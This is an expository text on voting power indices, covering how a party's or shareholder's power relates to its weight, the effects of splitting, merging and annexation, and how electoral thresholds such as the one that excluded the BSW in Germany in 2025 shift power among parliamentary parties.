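Some companies have one large shareholder and thousands of very small ones. Suppose the large shareholder has a share w of the votes, and the quota is more than w but less than 1 − w. In a random order, the share of votes already cast when the large shareholder joins is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1 − w. The large shareholder is pivotal if that share falls in a range of width w just below the quota. Its Shapley-Shubik index therefore approaches w/(1 − w) as the other shareholders become smaller and more numerous.

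A shareholder with 20 per cent of the votes should thus have about 25 per cent of the power. In *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, Petróczy (2026) calculated both indices for this case, with a quota of 50 per cent and equal weights for all the other shareholders.

| Small shareholders | Large shareholder's Shapley-Shubik index (%) | Large shareholder's normalised Banzhaf index (%) |
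|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25.5 | 47.7 |
| 100 | 24.8 | 74.4 |
| 200 | 24.9 | 97.7 |
| 300 | 24.9 | 99.9 |

The Shapley-Shubik index barely changes, while the Banzhaf index approaches 100 per cent. For a large shareholder with a share w of the votes, the Shapley-Shubik power-to-weight ratio is 1/(1 − w), which approaches 2 as w approaches one half.

A higher quota can reduce the large player's power below its weight. If the large player's weight w is more than 1 − q, where q is the quota, nothing can pass without it. *Voting Power and Proportional Representation of Voters* (Jelnov and Tauman, 2013) derives the average index in this case, which approaches (1 − q)/(1 − w) when there are many small players. A shareholder with 40 per cent of the votes has about 67 per cent of the power under simple majority, 42 per cent with a quota of 75 per cent and 17 per cent with a quota of 90 per cent. The large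 shareholder has a veto at the two higher quotas, but many small shareholders come close to having one too.

It is not obvious which index describes such bodies better. Petróczy cites Dennis Leech's finding that the Shapley-Shubik index tends to underestimate the largest shareholder's actual influence when the others are mostly very small. Petróczy therefore uses the Banzhaf index for the Board of Governors of the International Monetary Fund, where 191 member countries have very unequal votes. The board usually decides by simple majority but requires 85 per cent of the votes for some important issues. Among quotas from 50 to 87 per cent, the countries' Banzhaf indices are closest to their shares of the votes at 58 or 59 per cent.

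### Many players, none of them large

Power often comes closer to weight as the number of players grows. Penrose stated a result of this kind, now called Penrose's limit theorem, in 1952 without proving it. Under this theorem, with a quota of half the votes, the ratio between two players' Banzhaf indices approaches the ratio between their weights as more players join and each player's share of the votes shrinks toward zero. *Ready for the design of voting rules?* (2014) gives a formal version, in which players keep joining a game with fixed individual weights and a fixed relative quota.

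The theorem is not true in general. Ines Lindner and Guillermo Owen found a counterexample, which Jelnov and Tauman describe. Suppose 20 parties have 5 seats each and one party has a single seat, so a majority is 51 of 101 seats. Any eleven parties have a majority and no ten do, so the party with one seat is as powerful as the others. This remains true as more 5-seat parties are added two at a time, so a 5-seat party always has five times the weight of the one-seat party but the same power index.

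Lindner and Machover proved the theorem for some special cases in 2004. In one of them, the weights come from a finite list of whole numbers with no common factor, and the players of each weight always keep at least a fixed share of the total. *A note on limit results for the Penrose-Banzhaf index* (Kurz, 2018) shows that power can be far out of proportion to weight when the weights grow without limit. In a game with one player of weight 20,000, two million players of weight 1 and a quota of half the votes, the large player has 1 per cent of the votes and at least 98 per cent of the Banzhaf power. This can also happen with several large players. In a game with 23 players of weight 242, 2,662 players of weight 1 and a quota of half the votes, a large player has 242 times the votes of a small one but at least 1,500 times the Banzhaf power.

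The Banzhaf index can also depart from weight at other quotas. Kurz considers games in which half of the players have two votes and the other half have one. At any fixed quota other than 50 per cent, the ratio of a two-vote player's Banzhaf index to a one-vote player's does not approach 2 as the number of players grows.

The Shapley-Shubik index follows weight more closely. Abraham Neyman proved in 1982 that the gaps between the players' power and their shares of the votes add up to almost nothing if every player is small enough and the quota is not too close to zero or to the total. Lindner and Owen's example does not contradict this, because although the power of the party with one seat is nearly five times its share of the votes, the gap is less than 4 percentage points and shrinks as more parties join.

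Neyman's theorem does not specify how small the players must be. Kurz conjectures that, for the Shapley-Shubik index, the gaps add up to at most five times the largest player's share, divided by the smaller of q and 1 − q, where q is the quota as a share of the votes. The conjecture holds in all games with up to nine players. If it holds in general, the gaps in a company where nobody has more than 1 per cent of the votes would add up to at most 10 percentage points under simple majority. The formula is no help for a parliament like the Knesset elected in October 2026, where Likud has 22.5 per cent of the seats. It gives a limit of 225 percentage points, but the gaps can never add up to more than 200.

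Having many players also does not by itself bring power close to weight. *Approximating power by weights* (Kurz, 2018) describes a company with three major shareholders who own 35, 34 and 17 per cent, while small investors own the other 14 per cent. Any two of the major shareholders have a majority, but none of them has one with only the support of the small investors. The three therefore have equal power and the small investors have none, however many small investors there are.

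The quota can matter even when all players are nearly the same size. In *Power Distribution in Randomized Weighted Voting*, Oren, Filmus and colleagues (2014) consider an election in which a very large number of voters choose among the parties at random, so the parties end up almost equal in size. For most quotas, all parties have exactly the same power. But if the quota is a small multiple of the average party's size, the strongest party can have about twice the power of the weakest, because a few votes determine which groups of parties just reach the quota. This effect disappears for quotas near 50 per cent.

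### How well power fits weight in parliaments

Jelnov and Tauman studied the typical case instead of the worst one. They assume that every way of dividing the votes among n parties is equally likely, and calculate the expected ratio between a party's Shapley-Shubik index and its size. They prove that this expected ratio rises towards 1 as n grows, with the remaining gap roughly proportional to 1/n. The table applies their formulas to simple majority and shows the probability that one party has more than half of the votes.

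| Parties | Expected power-to-weight ratio | Chance that one party has a majority |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.72 | 75% |
| 5 | 0.81 | 31% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 2% |
| 20 | 0.95 | under 0.01% |

The expected ratio is below 1 because it counts all parties equally. If the parties were weighted by size, the average would always be exactly 1. Smaller parties therefore tend to have less power than their size suggests, and larger ones more. When one party has a majority, its ratio is between 1 and 2 and every other party's is 0.

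This also explains why power matches weight poorly when there are few parties. In *Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games*, Boratyn, Kirsch and colleagues (2019) calculate the average party sizes under the same assumption. With three parties, the averages are 61, 28 and 11 per cent of the votes. With six, the largest party averages 41 per cent. There are also fewer possible distributions of power when there are few parties. Boratyn and colleagues count only five essentially different games for three players when the quota is more than half, compared with 62 for five and 11,971 for seven. With so few games, many quite different election results must lead to the same distribution of power.

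Jelnov and Tauman's result is an average, and it depends on the assumption about party sizes. If one party always has 30 per cent of the votes and only the others vary, its expected ratio of power to weight approaches 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.43, as the number of other parties grows. The assumption does allow fairly large parties. With ten parties, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one has more than 20 per cent of the votes. The result does not hold for the Banzhaf index.

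Other assumptions about party sizes give similar results. *Shapley Values in Weighted Voting Games with Random Weights* (Filmus, Oren and Soundararajan, 2016) draws each player's weight independently from the same distribution. If the weights are equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the largest of n players has an expected index of about 2/n and the smallest about 2/n². Both are close to their typical vote shares. The quota hardly affects these figures unless it is very low or very high.

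Jelnov and Tauman tested their result on all 26 elections to the Dutch lower house from 1918 to 2010. For each election, they divided the Shapley-Shubik index of every party that won seats by its share of the vote, then averaged these ratios. The averages were above 0.9, and close to 1 when there were ten or more parties. This supports the theory, but the Netherlands is a favourable case because its very low electoral threshold lets in many parties. Leaving out the parties without seats also raises the ratios slightly, since the votes of the remaining parties add up to less than 100 per cent. The average can also be close to 1 when the ratios for some parties are well above or below it.

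Israel's new Knesset is another example. The table gives the Shapley-Shubik indices for the eleven lists elected in October 2026, as they stood before Together split. The quota is 61, and each list votes as one player.

| List | Seats | Share of seats (%) | Shapley-Shubik index (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likud | 27 | 22.5 | 25.8 | 1.15 |
| Yashar | 21 | 17.5 | 18.7 | 1.07 |
| Together | 12 | 10.0 | 9.4 | 0.94 |
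| Joint List | 11 | 9.2 | 7.4 | 0.81 |
| Democrats, Ra'am (each) | 8 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 0.98 |
| Yisrael Beytenu, Otzma Yehudit, United Torah Judaism (each) | 7 | 5.8 | 5.5 | 0.95 |
| Shas, Religious Zionist Party–Zehut (each) | 6 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 0.89 |

The average ratio for the eleven lists is 0.96, and the gaps between power and seats add up to 9 percentage points. The four lists that are big by votes have 59 per cent of the seats and 61 per cent of the power, for a joint ratio of 1.04, well below 2. The Joint List has the lowest ratio, although it has more seats than seven other lists. Its power is only slightly greater than that of the Democrats and Ra'am, which have three fewer seats. Like any power index, these figures do not account for which coalitions are politically likely.

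An electoral threshold loosens the fit between power and weight if it leaves fewer parties in parliament. Jelnov and Tauman mention the German election of 2009, in which 29 parties competed and six won seats. Under their assumption about party sizes, the expected ratio of power to weight is 0.97 with 29 parties and 0.84 with six. The real difference was surely much smaller, because most of the 23 excluded parties were tiny and the parties' sizes were not random. A threshold has a larger effect when it removes a party that others could have used to reach a majority.

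## When does it pay to split or merge under a minimum size?

Splitting and merging don't change the total weight or the quota, but they can change how much power each player has. Whether the players involved gain power depends mostly on the quota and on which splits the minimum size allows.

### The splitting game

Gafni and colleagues model splitting as a game played before the vote. Each big player chooses whether and how to divide its weight into parts, while small players make no choice. The parts then enter the weighted voting game as separate players, and each big player's payoff is the sum of its parts' power indices. This treats the index as a share of the rewards and assumes that the parts bargain separately. The index here is the Shapley-Shubik index unless another is named.

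Suppose the minimum size is 3, the quota is 24, and a player with 12 votes faces four players with 3 votes each. The votes total 24, so everyone must agree and all players have equal power. If the big player stays whole, it is one of five players and has 1/5 of the power. If it splits, two parts of 6 have 2/6 of the power between them, three parts of 4 have 3/7, and four parts of 3 have 4/8. Splitting as far as the minimum allows raises the player's power from 20 per cent to 50 per cent, its share of the votes.

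When n players must all agree, a player that splits into k parts holds k/(n + k − 1) of the power in total, which rises with every extra part. Aziz and Paterson (2009) point out in *False name manipulations in weighted voting games* that all the other players have the same incentive to split. Suppose three players have 12 votes each, four have 3 each, and the quota is 48, so all seven must agree. If nobody splits, each player has 1/7 of the power. If two of the big players split into four parts each, the third's share falls to 1/13. If the third also splits into four, it has 4/16 of the power, which equals its share of the votes.

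Any rule that pays people their exact Shapley value, the general measure behind the Shapley-Shubik index, can reward splitting. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) proves this with two data providers whose contributions are both needed. Each receives half of the reward, but if one registers under two names, it receives two thirds in total.

### When splitting destroys power

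Splitting can also greatly reduce a player's power. Gafni and colleagues consider two players with k votes each and a quota of k + 1. Each needs the other, so each has half of the power. One of them then splits into k single votes. These votes together are one short of the quota, so the player that stayed whole is pivotal unless it joins first. The player that split now has only 1/(k + 1) of the power. With k = 9, its power falls from 50 to 10 per cent.

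A minimum size limits this damage. If the player splits into m parts instead of k, its power is 1/(m + 1) by the same argument. With 9 votes and a minimum size of 3, it can split into at most three parts, so its power cannot fall below 25 per cent.

The same split can raise, lower or leave unchanged a player's power, depending on the quota. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2011) gives an example in which three players have 2 votes each and one splits into two players with 1 vote each. Before the split, every player has 1/3 of the power at all three quotas in the example.

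| Quota | Power of the two halves together, Shapley-Shubik | Power of the two halves together, normalised Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| 6 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

With a quota of 6, both halves of a split player are needed to win. With a quota of 5, the other two players need only one more vote, so either half can replace the other and neither has much power. Whatever the other two do, splitting is better at a quota of 6, staying whole is better at 5, and splitting never helps at 4. If all three split at a quota of 6, each is back at 1/3.

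Whether a split increases a player's power sometimes depends on which index is used. Aziz and colleagues consider one player with 2 votes, four with 1 vote each and a quota of 5. Splitting the first player makes all six players identical, so its two parts together have 1/3 of the power by either index. This is a loss by the Shapley-Shubik index, which gave the whole player 2/5, but a gain by the normalised Banzhaf index, which gave it 5/17.

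### What a minimum size changes

When s = 1, a lone big player can always make its power equal its share of the votes by splitting into single votes, even without knowing the quota. Its power can never exceed twice its share, so Gafni and colleagues conclude that a full split gives it at least half the power its best option would.

With a higher minimum, this guarantee fails for two reasons. One is that a player may have votes left over that are too few to form another part. Suppose the minimum is 3 and a player with 9 votes faces four players with 3 votes each. If the quota is 21, so that all must agree, the player can split into three identical parts, which together have 3/7 of the power, equal to their share of the votes. If the player has 8 votes and the quota is 20, it can split into only two parts, which together have 33 per cent of the power and 40 per cent of the votes.

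The other reason is that the small players may have different weights from the parts. Suppose the minimum size is 3, the quota is 8, and the players have 6, 4 and 4 votes. Any two players win together, so each has 1/3 of the power. The player with 6 votes can split exactly into 3 and 3, but the two parts together still have only 1/3 of the power. Whether or not it splits, its share of the power is below its 43 per cent share of the votes.

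A minimum size can also rule out every split that would increase a party's power, leaving only splits that don't. In a 100-seat parliament with a quota of 51, three parties have 40, 35 and 25 seats. Any two parties have a majority, so each party has 1/3 of the power. The table gives the largest party's power after various splits, if the other two stay whole.

| Parts of the 40-seat party | Highest minimum that allows this split | Power of the parts together (%) |
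|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 33.3 |
| 20, 20 | 20 | 33.3 |
| 14, 13, 13 | 13 | 40.0 |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 40.0 |
| five parts of 8 | 8 | 38.1 |
| eight parts of 5 | 5 | 42.2 |

Splitting into three parts pays because either rival now needs the other rival or any two of the three parts to reach a majority. Each part is therefore pivotal when it joins one rival and one other part. There are four such groups, and each adds 1/30 to the part's index, so the three parts together have 12/30.

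Splitting into two parts never changes this party's power. With a minimum between 14 and 20 seats, the party is therefore still big but gains nothing by splitting. With a minimum of 13, it can gain. More parts are not always better, since five parts have less power than four in the table.

### Can splits cut the big players' power by more than half?

The ceiling of 2 limits what the big players can gain as a group by splitting. Gafni and colleagues also conjecture that when s = 1, no combination of splits can reduce the big players' joint Shapley-Shubik power by more than half. The ceiling theorem is the special case in which every big player splits into single votes. Their joint power then equals their share of the votes, and the theorem implies that it was at most twice that before.

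They tested the conjecture on every game in which the small players have at most 24 votes and the big players together have at most 24. Comparing each of these 5,833,920 games with every way its big players could split gave 1,246,727,916 pairs. The big players' power before the splits was at most 1.958 times their power afterwards, and in most cases the ratio was close to 1.

The highest ratio, 2 − 1/24, equals the ratio for a player with 24 votes that splits fully against 23 single votes with a quota of 24. The lowest, 0.08, equals the ratio for a player with 24 votes that splits fully against 24 single votes when all must agree, which raises its power from 1/25 to 1/2. Both games are the largest of their kind that the search covered, so it gives no sign of a worse kind of game, but it cannot rule one out among larger games.

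The conjecture still seems to be open. Gafni and colleagues found it hard to prove even when the big players together can reach the quota and the small players together cannot. In that case, merging the big players into one would give that player all of the power, so the conjecture amounts to the claim that a big player is pivotal in at least half of all orders of the players. For example, with two players of 3 votes, four single votes and a quota of 5, a big player is pivotal in 60 per cent of orders.

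The conjecture does not carry over to higher minimum sizes. Suppose the minimum is 2, a player with 10 votes faces three players with 3 votes each, and the quota is 10, a simple majority of the 19 votes. The big player has all the power. If it splits into five players of 2, a part is pivotal when the players before it have 8 or 9 votes in total. Each of the 26 such groups adds 1/280 to the part's index, so the five parts have 130/280 of the power, or 46 per cent. The split cuts the player's power by a factor of 2.15. This cannot happen to a lone big player when s = 1, because its single votes cannot have less power than its rivals' single votes. Here each small player outweighs a part, and the three together have 54 per cent of the power with 47 per cent of the votes.

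The conjecture also concerns only the big players as a group. One big player can lose almost everything while another gains, as in the game with two players of k votes. For the other indices, even the group can lose more than half when s = 1. With the Banzhaf index, splitting fully would reduce the player with 3,200 votes among 64,000 single votes from nearly all of the power to 1/21. For the Deegan-Packel index, Gafni and colleagues describe a player with 16 votes facing 16 single votes, with a quota of 17. If the player splits into two players of 8, their combined index is about 0.10, down from 1/2.

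### Limits on two-way splits

Aziz and colleagues proved exact limits on how much a player's Shapley-Shubik index can change when it splits in two. In a game that had n players before the split, the two parts together have between 2/(n + 1) and 2n/(n + 1) times the original player's power. In a parliament of ten parties, a split could raise a party's power by at most 82 per cent or leave it with as little as 18 per cent of its former power. These limits also hold under a minimum size, because it only rules out some of the possible splits.

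The proof compares orders of joining. In every order where the whole player is pivotal, we can replace it with its two parts, side by side, in either order. One of the parts is then pivotal, so each old order gives at least two new ones. The split multiplies the number of possible orders by n + 1, which gives the lower limit of 2/(n + 1). Aziz and colleagues derive the upper limit by showing that each old order accounts for at most 2n new ones. The three players with 2 votes each reach the upper limit at a quota of 6 and the lower limit at a quota of 5.

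*False‐Name Manipulation in Weighted Voting Games* (Lasisi and Allan, 2016) studies splits into more than two parts, which can bring larger gains. When all n players must agree, splitting into k parts multiplies a player's power by kn/(n + k − 1), which approaches k as n grows.

Under the normalised Banzhaf index, splitting in two can at most double a player's power. Aziz and colleagues also prove that the player keeps at least 1/n of its former power, but they do not know whether any game comes close to this lower bound. In their worst example, a player with 200 votes faces 99 players with one vote each, and the quota is 150. The large player can win alone, so it has all of the power, but after splitting into two players with 100 votes each it has about 20 per cent. Its Shapley-Shubik index falls only to 50.5 per cent in the same game.

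Rey and Rothe (2014), in *False-Name Manipulation in Weighted Voting Games is Hard for Probabilistic Polynomial Time*, show that splitting in two never changes a player's total on the absolute Banzhaf index. Together, the two parts are pivotal for twice as many groups as the whole player was, but there are also twice as many groups. Splitting into three or more parts can change the total. In the example of two data providers who are both needed, one that splits into k parts has a total of k/2ᵏ, which is 1/2 for two parts, 3/8 for three and 1/4 for four.

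Profitable splits are common in games with randomly chosen weights. Aziz and colleagues generated games with 5 to 24 players, whose weights varied around an average of 200, and a quota anywhere up to the total weight. They tried every way of dividing a player's votes into two whole numbers. More than 95.5 per cent of the experiments had at least one split that raised the player's Shapley-Shubik index, and more than 92.5 per cent had one that raised its Banzhaf index. However, most splits were harmful. Fewer than 40 per cent of all splits raised the Shapley-Shubik index in any setting, and usually fewer than 30 per cent did.

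These experiments probably overstate the opportunities in a parliament. Most parliaments decide by simple majority, while the quotas in the experiments were often very low or very high. The experiments also had no minimum size. With a minimum of 100 votes, a player with 200 could split in two in only one way instead of 100, and a player with 199 could not split at all.

### Merging and annexation

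A voluntary merger benefits its members if the merged player has more power than they had in total. A merger is a split in reverse, so the same examples apply. With two players of 2 votes, two of 1 vote and a quota of 5, the two 1-vote players raise their joint power from 1/6 to 1/3 by merging. With a quota of 6, merging reduces it from 1/2 to 1/3. When all n players must agree, a merger of k < n players reduces their joint power from k/n to 1/(n − k + 1).

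A minimum size adds another reason to merge. Suppose four players have 5, 5, 2 and 2 votes and the quota is 8. Without a minimum, the two players with 2 votes have 1/6 of the power each and would have 1/3 together if they merged, so they gain nothing by merging. With a minimum of 3 votes, they are excluded if they stay apart, and the two players with 5 votes have half of the power each. If the two small players merge, they still have 1/3 of the power, so they now gain 1/3 by merging.

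An annexation is different because one player takes over another's weight and need not share the gains. It benefits the annexing player whenever the enlarged player has more power than the annexing player had alone. Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover proved that an annexation can never reduce the annexing player's power on the Shapley-Shubik index. Aziz and colleagues add that annexing a heavier player is always at least as good as annexing a lighter one.

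Neither result holds for the normalised Banzhaf index. Aziz and colleagues give the example of players with 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 votes and a quota of 11. If the largest player annexes a one-vote player, its normalised index falls from 47.8 to 47.2 per cent. Its absolute index rises from 33/64 to 17/32, but the absolute index of each of the four remaining one-vote players doubles from 1/64 to 1/32, so the largest player's share of the total falls. In another of their games, with weights of 3, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1 and a quota of 9, a player with 3 votes gains more by annexing the player with 2 votes than by annexing the other player with 3.

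On the normalised Banzhaf index, annexing one player cannot cut the annexing player's power by more than half, and annexing a player at least as heavy as oneself never reduces it. Rey and Rothe show that annexation never reduces the absolute Banzhaf index, so the losses come from the normalisation. They matter only if the normalised index determines how the players divide the rewards.

### How hard is it to find a profitable split?

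Aziz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a player can gain power by splitting is NP-hard, for both the Shapley-Shubik and the normalised Banzhaf index. No known method quickly solves every large case of an NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

The proof for the Banzhaf index starts from the partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers can be divided into two groups with equal sums. Each number becomes a player with eight times that many votes, one extra player has 2 votes, and the quota is 4X + 2, where X is the sum of the numbers. The other players have 8X votes in total, so the extra player can be pivotal only if some of them have exactly 4X, which requires an equal division of the numbers. If an equal division exists, the extra player gains by splitting into two players with one vote each. Otherwise, it has no power whether it splits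 or not. A quick test for profitable splits would therefore also solve the partition problem.

Rey and Rothe showed that these problems are probably much harder than that. For the Shapley-Shubik and absolute Banzhaf indices, deciding whether a merger raises the players' total power is PP-complete. PP problems involve comparing the sizes of very large collections, while NP problems only require deciding whether a solution exists. The result holds for the Shapley-Shubik index even if only two players of equal weight merge. Deciding whether a split raises a player's total power is also PP-complete if the weights of the parts are given, and at least as hard if the player has to choose them. Annexing a single player never lowers the annexer's power on these two indices, and deciding whether it raises that power is NP-complete.

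Hardness doesn't protect a parliament of ten parties, because it describes how the work grows as games get larger. Ten parties can form only 1,024 groups, and a computer can check all of them almost instantly. Small weights also make the calculation easier. If the number of parts is limited, Aziz and colleagues have a method whose running time grows only moderately with the size of the weights, and no party has more than a few hundred seats.

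A minimum size makes the search even easier. In the Knesset elected in October 2026, Likud could divide its 27 seats in 3,010 ways if parties could have a single seat, but in only 81 ways with a minimum of 4 seats (both counts include staying whole). With that minimum, the six lists that could split have 131,220 combinations of choices, and an ordinary computer can check them all. Before an election, however, a party does not know how many votes each list will win or how its own voters would divide.

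The difficulty matters more for a company with thousands of shareholders and millions of shares, but estimates can replace exact calculations. Aziz and colleagues estimated each index in their experiments from random orders or groups of players. With about six million samples, the error is almost certainly below 0.001. Estimates can miss very small gains, but a player would have little reason to split for those.

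Planning which players to exclude is also hard in general. *Control by Deleting Players from Weighted Voting Games Is NP^PP-Complete* (2025) shows that the problem of changing a player's Banzhaf power by deleting other players is complete for NP^PP, a class that contains all of PP. An electoral threshold is a much simpler case because it removes parties in order of size, starting with the smallest. With ten parties, it can leave at most ten different sets of survivors, and anyone who knows the votes can calculate every party's power in each.

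## What happens to everyone else's power when a threshold excludes a party?

When an electoral threshold excludes a party, each remaining party gains seats roughly in proportion to its votes. Some of these parties also gain power, but others can lose it even though they have more seats.

### How excluded votes create new majorities

If the parties below the threshold together win a share e of the valid votes, each remaining party's share of the seats is its share of the votes divided by 1 − e, apart from rounding. For example, if the threshold excludes 10 per cent of the votes, a party with 27 per cent of the votes gets 30 per cent of the seats. Every remaining party's share grows by the same factor, so their relative sizes stay the same.

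However, a smaller share of the votes is now enough for a majority. If the threshold excludes a share e of the votes, a group of the remaining parties needs more than (1 − e)/2 of all votes, which is 50 per cent if nobody is excluded and 45 per cent if a tenth of the votes are. In the second case, a group with 47 per cent goes from losing to winning, while groups with 30 or 60 per cent are unaffected. The power of the remaining parties therefore changes in jumps, when the required share falls below a group's share or when a group loses a member it needed.

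The 100-seat house from the opening section shows the effect such a jump can have. Its four parties won 46, 40, 10 and 4 per cent of the vote. Without a threshold, their Shapley-Shubik indices are 5/12, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/12. A 5 per cent threshold removes the smallest party and leaves the others with 48, 42 and 10 seats. Any two of them now have a majority, so each has 1/3 of the power. The largest party has gained two seats, but its power has fallen from 42 to 33 per cent, because its two rivals no longer need the smallest party to outvote it.

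A formula that Steven Brams and Paul Affuso published in 1976 shows exactly where the jump happens. Kakimura and Terai (2025) build on it in *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series* to calculate the Banzhaf index quickly. To find one party's power, we multiply together the factors (1 + xʷ) for all the other parties, where w is each one's number of seats. In the product, the number in front of xʲ counts the groups of other parties with exactly j seats in total. The party is pivotal for the groups that fall short of the quota but would reach it with the party's seats.

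For the party with 46 seats, the product is (1 + x⁴⁰)(1 + x¹⁰)(1 + x⁴) = 1 + x⁴ + x¹⁰ + x¹⁴ + x⁴⁰ + x⁴⁴ + x⁵⁰ + x⁵⁴. The party is pivotal for five of the eight groups, those with 5 to 50 seats. After the exclusion, the party has 48 seats and the product is 1 + x¹⁰ + x⁴² + x⁵². The party is now pivotal for two of the four groups, those with 3 to 50 seats. The group that had 50 seats now has 52, so it wins without the largest party.

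### The German election of February 2025

The BSW, a party that Sahra Wagenknecht founded in 2024, won 4.981 per cent of the second votes in the German election of 23 February 2025. Its 2,472,947 votes were 9,529 short of 5 per cent. It won no constituencies, so it did not qualify for the exception for parties that win three. According to the Walsroder Zeitung's *Keine Neuauszählung der Bundestagswahl* (2026), no party had ever missed the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, so narrowly.

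The Bundeswahlleiterin's *2025 Bundestag election* (2025) gives the official distribution of the 630 seats. The CDU and its Bavarian sister party, the CSU, sit together as the Union and have 208 seats. The other parties with seats are the AfD on the far right, the Social Democrats (SPD), the Greens, the Left and the SSW. The SSW won one seat with 0.2 per cent of the votes because parties of national minorities are exempt from the threshold. The lists that won no seats received 13.7 per cent of the votes between them.

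To see how the BSW's exclusion changed the parties' power, we can distribute the seats again with the BSW included. The German method divides each party's votes by a common divisor and rounds to the nearest whole number, with the divisor chosen so that the seats add up to 630. A divisor of 68,100 reproduces the official result. Including the BSW's votes raises the divisor to about 71,900, because the number of seats stays the same.

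| Party | Seats, official | Shapley-Shubik index, official (%) | Seats with the BSW | Shapley-Shubik index with the BSW (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union | 208 | 40.0 | 197 | 33.3 |
| AfD | 152 | 23.3 | 144 | 26.7 |
| SPD | 120 | 23.3 | 113 | 16.7 |
| Greens | 85 | 6.7 | 80 | 10.0 |
| Left | 64 | 6.7 | 61 | 10.0 |
| BSW | – | – | 34 | 3.3 |
| SSW | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The BSW's exclusion gave every party except the SSW between 4.9 and 6.3 per cent more seats. The Union and the SPD also gained power, but the AfD, the Greens and the Left lost some. The SPD's power index rose by two fifths to equal the AfD's, although the AfD has 32 more seats.

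The changes come from the list of minimal winning groups, meaning groups that have at least 316 seats but would lose their majority if any member left:

| Official result | Seats | With the BSW | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union, AfD | 360 | Union, AfD | 341 |
| Union, SPD | 328 | Union, SPD, Greens | 390 |
| Union, Greens, Left | 357 | Union, SPD, Left | 371 |
| AfD, SPD, Greens | 357 | Union, SPD, BSW | 344 |
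| AfD, SPD, Left | 336 | Union, Greens, Left | 338 |
| | | AfD, SPD, Greens | 337 |
| | | AfD, SPD, Left | 318 |
| | | AfD, Greens, Left, BSW | 319 |

With the BSW in parliament, the Union and the SPD would have 310 seats, six short of a majority, and would need a third party. The Greens, the Left, the BSW or the AfD could fill that role. Without the BSW, the Union and the SPD have a majority with 328 seats, so the other parties lose the influence they would have had as possible partners.

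The Union and the SPD had 44.9 per cent of the votes. A majority took about 45.6 per cent with the BSW's votes counted and about 43.1 per cent without them, so the two parties had a majority only because the BSW was excluded. No other group made up only of parties that won seats went from a minority to a majority in this way. The AfD, the SPD and the Left had 46.0 per cent, which was enough in both cases, though only narrowly with the BSW's votes counted.

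The Union and the SPD needed the threshold to exclude a little over 10 per cent of the votes for a joint majority. The liberal FDP, which won 4.3 per cent, mattered as much as the BSW did. If the FDP's votes had counted and the BSW's had not, the excluded share would have been 9.4 per cent, and the two parties would have had 312 seats, short of a majority.

### Gaining power while losing seats

If the BSW had qualified, the AfD would have had eight fewer seats, the Greens five fewer and the Left three fewer, yet all three parties would have had more power. Brams and Affuso called this the paradox of new members in their 1976 article. A new member reduces the old members' shares of the votes but can make some of them more powerful. Luxembourg, for example, gained power after the European Economic Community grew in 1973.

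The paradox does not depend on the choice of index here. With the BSW in parliament, the AfD's normalised Banzhaf index would be 25.0 per cent instead of 23.1, and the Greens and the Left would have 10.7 per cent each instead of 7.7.

A lower threshold can even reverse the direction of the change. With a threshold of 4 per cent, both the BSW and the FDP would have qualified:

| Party | Seats with a 4% threshold | Shapley-Shubik index (%) |
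|---|---|---|
| Union | 188 | 36.7 |
| AfD | 137 | 23.3 |
| SPD | 108 | 16.7 |
| Greens | 76 | 10.0 |
| Left | 58 | 6.7 |
| BSW | 33 | 3.3 |
| FDP | 29 | 3.3 |
| SSW | 1 | 0 |

Admitting the BSW alone cuts the Union's share of power from 40.0 to 33.3 per cent. If the FDP is admitted as well, the Union loses another nine seats, but its share of power rises to 36.7 per cent. One reason is that the AfD, the SPD and the Left fall from 318 seats to 303, so they can no longer outvote the Union without a fourth party. The AfD and the Left gain power when the BSW is admitted, then lose some when the FDP is added.

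In 2005, Agnieszka Rusinowska and Adrian van Deemen published a study of the paradox in the German parliament. The arrival of the Greens in the 1980s is a clear example. In 1987 the Union won 223 seats, the SPD 186, the FDP 46 and the Greens 42, not counting the deputies from West Berlin, who could not vote on laws. A majority was 249, so the Union could win with any one of the other parties, and the others could win only if all three voted together. This gave the Union half of the power and each of the other parties one sixth. If the threshold had excluded the Greens, the Union would have had about 244 seats, the SPD 203 and the FDP 50. Any two of these parties would have had a majority, so the Union's power would have been only one third, even with about 21 more seats.

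Four years earlier, the Greens' entry had the opposite effect on the Union. In 1983 the Union won 48.8 per cent of the votes and 244 of 498 seats. Without the Greens, it would have had about 258 seats, an absolute majority, and so all of the power. The Greens' entry cut its share of the power to one half. The Union lost a similar number of seats because of the Greens in both elections. In 1983 this took away its majority, but in 1987 it would have been short of a majority even without them.

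A new party can also leave the other parties' power unchanged. The PDS got its 30 seats in 1994 through the exception for parties that win three constituencies. The Union had 294 seats, the SPD 252, the Greens 49 and the FDP 47, and a majority was 337. No combination of these four parties had between 307 and 336 seats, so the PDS could never turn a losing combination into a majority. Its Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf indices were both 0. If the threshold had kept it out, the other four parties would have had more seats but the same power. The BSW would have had only four more seats than the PDS, in a smaller house, but its entry would have changed every larger party's power.

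### Leaving out coalitions with the AfD

The Shapley-Shubik index treats a coalition of the Union and the AfD the same as one of the Union and the SPD. After the 2025 election, the other parties refused to form a government with the AfD. Much of the AfD's 23.3 per cent on the index is therefore power it could not use to form a government, and the other parties' figures also count coalitions with the AfD that they would not join.

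The calculation can leave out coalitions that include the AfD. The other parties then need 316 of the 478 seats they hold together, about a two-thirds majority. If the BSW were in parliament, the parties other than the AfD would need 316 of 486.

| Party | Official result (%) | With the BSW (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Union | 58.3 | 53.3 |
| SPD | 25.0 | 20.0 |
| Greens | 8.3 | 11.7 |
| Left | 8.3 | 11.7 |
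| BSW | – | 3.3 |
| SSW | 0 | 0 |

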